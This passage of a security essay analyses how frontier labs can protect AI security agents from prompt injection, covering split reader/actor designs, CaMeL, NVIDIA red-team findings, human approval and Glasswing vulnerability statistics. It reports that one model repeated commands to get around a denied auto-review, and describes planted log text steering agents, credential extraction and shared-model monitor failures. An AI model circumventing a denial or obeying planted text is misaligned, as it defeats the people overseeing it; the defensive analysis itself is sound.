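A response agent normally has all three properties. It reads what intruders write, holds credentials for the company's machines and can isolate those machines. A SOC that wants to follow the rule therefore has to divide the agent's work between separate components.

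### How GitHub separates reading from writing

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which Microsoft recommends as a model, divide the work of a coding agent in this way. The agent reads the repository and any issues or comments with a read-only token. It runs in a container with a firewall that limits its connections. A separate program holds the key for the language model, so the agent never has it.

To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent writes a structured request instead of acting directly. After the agent finishes, other software checks the request against limits the workflow's author set in advance, such as which kinds of change are allowed and how many. A further check looks for leaked secrets and signs of an attack. A separate job with write permission carries out the request only if it passes both checks.

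If Guan's pull request title had hijacked an agent in such a workflow, the agent would have had no model key to publish and no token that could change the code. But an attacker could still get the agent to request a misleading comment or an unsafe patch. The request would have the right format, and the check for attacks may itself rely on a language model.

The delay is one drawback of this design. The agent can't see the result of a change while it is working, so it can't correct a mistake until the next run. The author also has to anticipate every kind of output the agent will need.

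### A divided SOC agent

A SOC can use the same separation. One component, the reader, is a language model that reads the raw logs. It has no tools or credentials and can only fill in a form with fixed fields. A second component holds the credentials for isolating machines and resetting accounts. It receives the completed form but never the log text. It can be an ordinary program, since choosing an action from a short list seldom requires a language model. A rule or a person approves any action that could disrupt the company.

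Suppose an outsider tries a stolen password on a lab's remote-access server and puts a planted message in the username field. The server logs the attempt, the SIEM raises an alert and the reader receives the entry. If the message misleads the reader, the completed form might look like one of these:

| Field | Correct value | False values that hide the attack | False values that disrupt the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
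| Event | Use of a stolen password | Authorised test | Use of a stolen password |
| Source | An outside address | An outside address | The payroll server |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Recommended action | Reset the account | Close the alert | Isolate the payroll server |

Every value in the table is one the form allows, so a format check would accept all three versions. The separation still prevents the attacker from running their own commands, because no field can contain one, and from using the form to send out an access token. But the attacker can choose among the actions on the list.

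Several additions would reduce the remaining risk. Software can copy the source address from the server's record, as Nguyen's defence did, so the reader can't change it. Conventional detection rules can examine the original entry and set a minimum severity, which the reader can raise but not lower. If a rule recognises the use of a stolen password, the planted message can't close the alert. The minimum would also keep open some false alarms that the reader had correctly dismissed, which would give analysts more work.

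An attack that matches no rule could still get through if the reader wrongly judges the message harmless. The SOC is then worse off only if it had dropped other defences because it trusted the reader, as is also true when a classifier misses malware.

The form can't safely have a free-text field if another language model will read it. The model filling in the form could copy the attacker's message into that field, and the second model might follow it, as Cursor did when Sentry's agent passed on a planted fix. When a component needs to identify a username or file name, it can use a reference number and leave the text in the SIEM. Fixed fields do lose detail. An intrusion that fits none of the listed event types has to go to an analyst, and it may be the kind that most needs a quick response.

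CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, allows more flexible work. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data and extracts the values the program needs. The interpreter that runs the program records where every value came from and checks each action against a set of rules before running it.

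For example, an analyst might ask the system to isolate the machine named in an alert if the machine had contacted a known malicious address. The first model would write those steps before anyone had opened the log, so text in the log couldn't add a step. A rule could require the machine's name to come from the lab's inventory, and the interpreter would reject a name that came from the attacker's text.

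On AgentDojo, a collection of everyday tasks for testing agents, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The gap could be wider in a SOC, because investigators often choose each step based on what they just found, and a program written in advance can't anticipate every step. Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's rules. CaMeL wasn't designed to stop planted text from making a summary false, so it too would allow some wrong verdicts.

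### What NVIDIA's testers found

These designs assume the components really are separate. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports what the company's AI Red Team, which carries out authorised attacks, learned from testing several agents over six months. The agents it could exploit usually had the same four weaknesses: anyone could talk to them, and they could run arbitrary code, make outbound connections without limits, and read secrets in plain text.

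The most common weakness was a lack of access control. Several agents held an individual employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. At a frontier lab with this flaw, an intruder with one engineer's laptop could question a security operations center (SOC) agent directly, without planting anything in a log. NVIDIA recommends limiting each agent to named users and giving it no more access than the person using it has. Matching the user's access makes an agent less useful to junior analysts, who would have to ask a colleague with more access to run some searches.

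#### Sandboxes

Many agents have a command line because one general tool is easier to provide than a separate tool for every task. NVIDIA recommends avoiding this where possible. Some teams use a second model to review commands, but it tends to approve `pytest` and `npm install` because developers run them so often. Both commands can run code that an attacker supplied, as AI Now's geopy script did.

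An agent without a command line may still be able to run code if it can write files, because it could change a settings file that another program later runs. NVIDIA therefore recommends having the operating system limit the agent to writing in a folder from which nothing can run. Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code Action, where the sandbox covered commands but not the tool for reading files. A sandbox has to cover every tool the agent has. This takes more engineering, and it slows some investigations because someone has to copy the evidence into the sandbox.

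#### Limits on outbound connections

When a firewall blocked all connections except those on a short list, the testers could no longer open a direct channel to the machine and had to work through the agent. The agent sometimes refused, and they had to restart the session and persuade it again. NVIDIA found that this slowed them and made their attacks less reliable.

The choice of allowed sites still matters because an attacker can send data out through them. Meged got data out through Hugging Face and Guan through GitHub, both of which the agents were allowed to use. A SOC agent may also need to look up unfamiliar addresses or download a suspicious file, which a short list would block. A separate lookup service could do this for the agent, but every request would take longer and the service would need limits too.

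#### Secrets managers

When a blocked network kept the testers from sending a credential out directly, they often led the agent step by step into printing it in the chat. NVIDIA found credentials in code repositories, command histories, settings files and environment variables. It recommends keeping them in a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials and releases them when needed, and giving each credential only to the process that uses it.

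With a secrets manager, the agent can ask another program to isolate a laptop without ever seeing the password. This prevents a hijacked agent from stealing the password, but the agent can still ask to isolate machines it shouldn't. If an intruder or an outage takes the secrets manager offline, the agent can't respond to attacks, so analysts need a backup way to isolate machines.

NVIDIA gives no success rates and doesn't say how many agents it tested. Most were chat agents that the testers could talk to directly, which is easier than attacking through log entries. The company also lists its own sandbox software among the solutions. Even so, independent researchers found the same weaknesses in the AI code reviewers discussed earlier.

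### Who approves disruptive actions

NVIDIA's testers often got an agent to comply by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging it, so an agent's own judgement about when to ask permission is weak protection. OpenAI tested this kind of judgement by giving models a policy on when to stop and ask the user, in simulated office work that contained no planted instructions. It reports that the policy reduced unintended harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

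A model may also try to get around a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 5% of runs after Codex's auto-review had denied a request, mostly by repeating a similar command, while Astra never did. Software outside the model should block an action until someone approves it, because that protection works whichever model the SOC uses.

Anthropic's study of paid testers showed that people review requests unreliably when they receive too many. If a SOC agent needed permission for five steps in each of 200 daily alerts, it would generate 1,000 requests a day. If the SOC allowed searches automatically and required approval only for disruptive actions, the number might fall to ten or twenty, and an analyst could check each one against the original logs instead of the agent's summary.

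Waiting for that analyst gives an intruder time. Someone copying data at one gigabit per second could take 75 gigabytes in ten minutes. A lab can avoid the delay for actions that are easy to reverse, such as isolating a single laptop for half an hour, by letting the system take them without approval. The lab would need to limit how often this can happen, though even a limit of five laptops an hour would let an attacker disrupt 120 in a day if nobody intervened. Isolating a domain controller or a server that holds model weights should always require a person's approval, even though a delay there may do the most harm.

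## What frontier labs gain from AI defences and how to set it against the added risk

Isolation, narrow credentials and human approval reduce the harm a hijacked agent can do, but some risk remains. A frontier lab should accept that risk only if the tool prevents more breaches than it causes. The easiest benefit to count is the number of software flaws that AI finds before attackers do. Anthropic has published detailed figures on this for its Project Glasswing.

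### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The partners, including Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, used it to search their own software for flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 22 May update, reports that they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month.

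Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison wasn't controlled, and Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the false positive rate better than human testers', but Anthropic gives no figure for either rate. All these results are self-reported.

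Anthropic also used the model to search for security flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which its own systems depend on. Claude first produces candidates, which are suspected flaws that nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each candidate, judges its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to skip this step and send them all the candidates unchecked.

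Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the programme's totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

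The two columns aren't exactly comparable. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found before the November update that many of its reports duplicated its other findings, and stopped counting the duplicates.

### How many findings are real

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or maintainers don't intend to fix it, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. The programme also prioritises the most serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed.

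The model is less reliable at judging severity. As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) as high or critical. A security team that trusted the model's ratings would have spent more than a third of its urgent investigations on flaws that were less severe than rated or didn't exist.

The curl project has had a much worse experience. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 of them, of which curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet judged nine. So only 24% of the reports it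 had judged were vulnerabilities.

These reports came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service launched in October that leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves. But the lack of checking can't fully explain the difference, because the 94.2% rate also comes from the first time anyone examined the model's candidates. The firms may have received better candidates, or classified some bugs as vulnerabilities when curl's developers would not have. Curl is also only one project, and it could have fewer real flaws left to find because it has been examined unusually well.

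Duplicates among Anthropic's findings rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which is better evidence that its count of candidates is inflated than that other people found the flaws first. Anthropic calls a finding a duplicate when it matches another of its own. It withdraws findings that match an issue somebody else already knew about, and it had withdrawn only 419 for all reasons. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and their exploitation, had warned that others would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. It treats the increase as confirmation and as one reason to doubt the 94.2% figure.

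Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic asks readers to trust its numbers while withholding the details. Anthropic withholds them with reason, since describing an unpatched flaw publicly would help attackers. It partly answers the objection by publishing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing the document changes the string. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't rewritten them. Readers still need those details to judge whether a flaw is real or serious.

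### Found but not fixed

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it or blocks access to it. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still within the 90 days Anthropic normally allows before publishing details, some had probably released patches without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Several had told Anthropic they were short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

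The first reason no longer explains much. By 2 November, more than 160 days had passed since Anthropic sent the last of the 1,596 reports in its May total. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of the reports still had no patch that Anthropic knew of. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the May total probably included duplicates and Anthropic misses some patches.

VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and Anthropic's published definitions don't explain why this differs from 629. Both numbers are small, but VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 candidates makes the programme look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported to them.

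Anthropic plans to cut the disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This may make some projects act sooner. But maintainers who couldn't patch a flaw in 90 days probably won't do it in 30, and attackers would learn the details while the software was still vulnerable.

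Companies can fix flaws faster when they own the code. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws itself, and customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial code scanner, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. A frontier lab can do the same with its own software, but for the open-source software it depends on, it has to wait for maintainers or write and maintain its own patches.

Unfixed findings are also a risk. VulnCheck points out that attackers may discover and exploit the same flaws before Anthropic reports them. A lab that scans its own code faster than it can repair it builds up a list of ways into its systems. An intruder who stole that list wouldn't have to search for flaws, so the lab should guard it as carefully as its credentials.

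It is hard to tell how many attacks the programme has prevented. VulnCheck has linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. It takes the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But that number would also be low if patches had arrived in time, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

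### Flaws in security software

Some of the flaws Claude found were in defensive tools. Anthropic lists three high-severity flaws in ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, all in code that unpacks files. Ormandy found some of Symantec's flaws in the same kind of code ten years earlier. Claude also found two memory errors in Suricata, which monitors networks for intrusions, and flaws in runc and Firecracker, which isolate programs from the machine they run on.

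A lab that uses such software benefits from these discoveries once it installs the fixes. The discoveries are also relevant to AI Now's objection that sandboxes have flaws, because AI can help find some of those flaws before an attacker uses one to escape.

Anthropic has since tried a method that depends less on finding every flaw. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Claude examined 25 projects for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, people who hadn't logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature switched off by default. After Anthropic reported this, OpenSSH's developers released a version that made about 20% of the code unreachable without logging in. A change like this protects against unknown flaws in that code as well as known ones.

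Google's Big Sleep agent found its first previously unknown flaw in real software in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Glasswing's results don't reliably show how well Big Sleep or OpenAI's Daybreak and Patch the Planet programmes work, because confirmation and patch rates depend on the model, the projects it searches and who checks the findings. A fair comparison would count the serious flaws that maintainers confirmed and patched within a fixed period.

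### What labs report about their own systems

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He describes the number as representative of what AI is finding across the industry (quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*).

This figure is more relevant than the open-source figures to a lab deciding whether to use AI review, because it concerns a frontier lab's own systems and counts only fixed issues. But it comes from Anthropic itself, and a "security issue" can be anything from a serious flaw to a badly chosen setting. The total doesn't show how many of the issues could have helped an intruder reach model weights or training code.

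Anthropic also uses Claude to review the designs of new projects. Claude compares a design document with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and suggests protections. Anthropic says this saved most of its application security team's time. Using Claude this way makes Anthropic safer if its reviews are about as good as the team's were and the team spends the saved time on harder problems, but the time saved is not evidence of either.

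In May Anthropic also promised to scan every open-source package it adopts. Scanning could catch flaws and malicious code that nobody would otherwise have looked for, but Friendly Fire exploits this same task.

The benefit of AI in detection and response is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account. One success is little evidence of how often the model would miss such a fraud or block a legitimate payment.

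Canale's simulation helps show when an AI analyst is useful. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, and its analysts have time to check 200. If they choose at random, they will find two attacks a day on average. A model that dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 40% of the real attacks, roughly as in the simulation, leaves 105 alerts. The analysts can check them all and find six attacks. But a SOC with enough staff to check all 1,000 alerts would find ten attacks without the model and only six with it.

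These numbers are based on the assumptions that analysts recognise every attack they check and choose alerts at random, but real SOCs don't choose at random. A lab could get better evidence by giving two groups of analysts the same past alerts, letting only one group use the assistant, and comparing how long each group takes and which attacks it misses. Some of the alerts should contain planted text, or the test will measure the benefit without the risk.

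### Calculating the balance

A lab can compare the benefit and the risk of a tool with a simple sum:

Net reduction in yearly breach risk = R − (h × c)

Here R is the breach risk the tool removes in a year, h is the chance that an attacker hijacks the tool in that year, and c is the chance that a hijack causes a breach.

These numbers are invented. Suppose AI code review lowers a lab's yearly chance of a breach by 2 percentage points, and there is an 18% chance that somebody hijacks the reviewer during the year, as in the earlier example of 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success.

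| Chance that a hijack causes a breach | Breach risk the tool adds | Overall effect on breach risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 points | Rises by 7 points |
| 11% | About 2 points | Almost no change |
| 2% | About 0.4 points | Falls by about 1.6 points |

The lab breaks even when c = R/h = 2/18, or about 11%. The first row might describe a reviewer that can reach release credentials, and the last row one that works on a disposable machine and can only write a report. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has introduced restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. These could also lower c if they keep a hijacked tool away from the weights.

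In the first row, switching to a model that attackers hijack half as often would still leave the lab worse off, because the reviewer would add 4.5 points of risk and remove only 2. Isolation would help more, because even if attackers were certain to hijack the reviewer every year, the lab would still gain as long as fewer than 2% of hijacks caused a breach.

The 2 points of benefit need the same scrutiny. Suppose the lab has a 10% chance of a breach each year without the tool, and half of that risk comes from software flaws. If the tool finds half of those flaws and the lab fixes 80% of what it finds in time, the benefit is:

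10% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2 percentage points

If the lab fixed only 12% of flaws, the share that open-source maintainers had patched by November, the benefit would fall to 0.3 points. Even the well-isolated reviewer in the last row of the table would then add slightly more risk than it removed. Hiring engineers to fix flaws may therefore help the lab more than buying a better scanner.

A lab has to weigh the benefit against the added risk separately for each tool. Most of the evidence of benefit comes from scanners that search existing code, which can work without credentials or an internet connection. Many of the successful hijacks involved agents that handled outsiders' pull requests, issues or log entries and could act on them. Crediting a response agent with a scanner's benefit would make the agent look much safer than it is.

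### What the sum leaves out

The sum treats h as fixed, but an attacker who values a lab's model weights can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, making 2,000 independent attempts instead of 200 raises the chance of at least one hijack to 86% and lowers the break-even value of c from about 11% to 2.3%. Attackers can also work around repairs. If a system has ten flaws that would each let an intruder in, and AI review finds eight, the intruder can use one of the other two. The benefit may then be much smaller than fixing 80% of the flaws would suggest, although the remaining two will take more work to find.

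Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a fifth of hijacks would cause a breach without a monitor, and a monitor stops 90% of those. Then c, the share of hijacks that cause a breach, is 2%. But if the monitor runs on the same model as the reviewer, the planted text may mislead both. If the monitor stops only half of the dangerous hijacks, c rises to 10%, and the tool's net benefit in the example falls from about 1.6 points to 0.2. Przymus and colleagues' AI filter and AI code reviewer had overlapping failures of this kind.

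Staff may come to rely on the tool too much. R should include only the risk the tool removes beyond what people and older software already removed. If human reviewers would have prevented 1.5 of the 2 points, and the lab stops using them, it gains only 0.5 points. It then breaks even when about 3% of hijacks cause a breach.

Once Anthropic was confident in Claude's risk assessments, it let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the launch as low-risk. This may be sensible, since it leaves the security staff more time for dangerous projects. But the security team might never see a project that Claude wrongly rates as low-risk, and an intruder using an employee's account could write a design document to get that rating. People could recheck a random sample of the projects that teams approved themselves, as a SOC can with closed alerts.

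The calculation also assumes that attackers do not improve. AI Now disputes that AI has helped attackers, but HotHardware reports that Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using a zero-day exploit developed with AI. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises companies to assume that somebody will eventually find any bug that reaches their live systems. If attackers find flaws faster, a lab without AI review has a higher yearly chance of a breach, even if its own systems stay the same.

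Suppose better AI doubles the risk from unfixed flaws, so that the reviewer removes 4 percentage points of risk instead of 2. The tool would then do more good than harm as long as fewer than 22% of hijacks led to a breach. But attackers could use the same AI to write better prompt injections. If the yearly chance of a hijack also doubled, to 36%, the break-even point would return to about 11%. The net benefit of the well-isolated reviewer and the net harm from the one with release credentials would both be twice as large as before.
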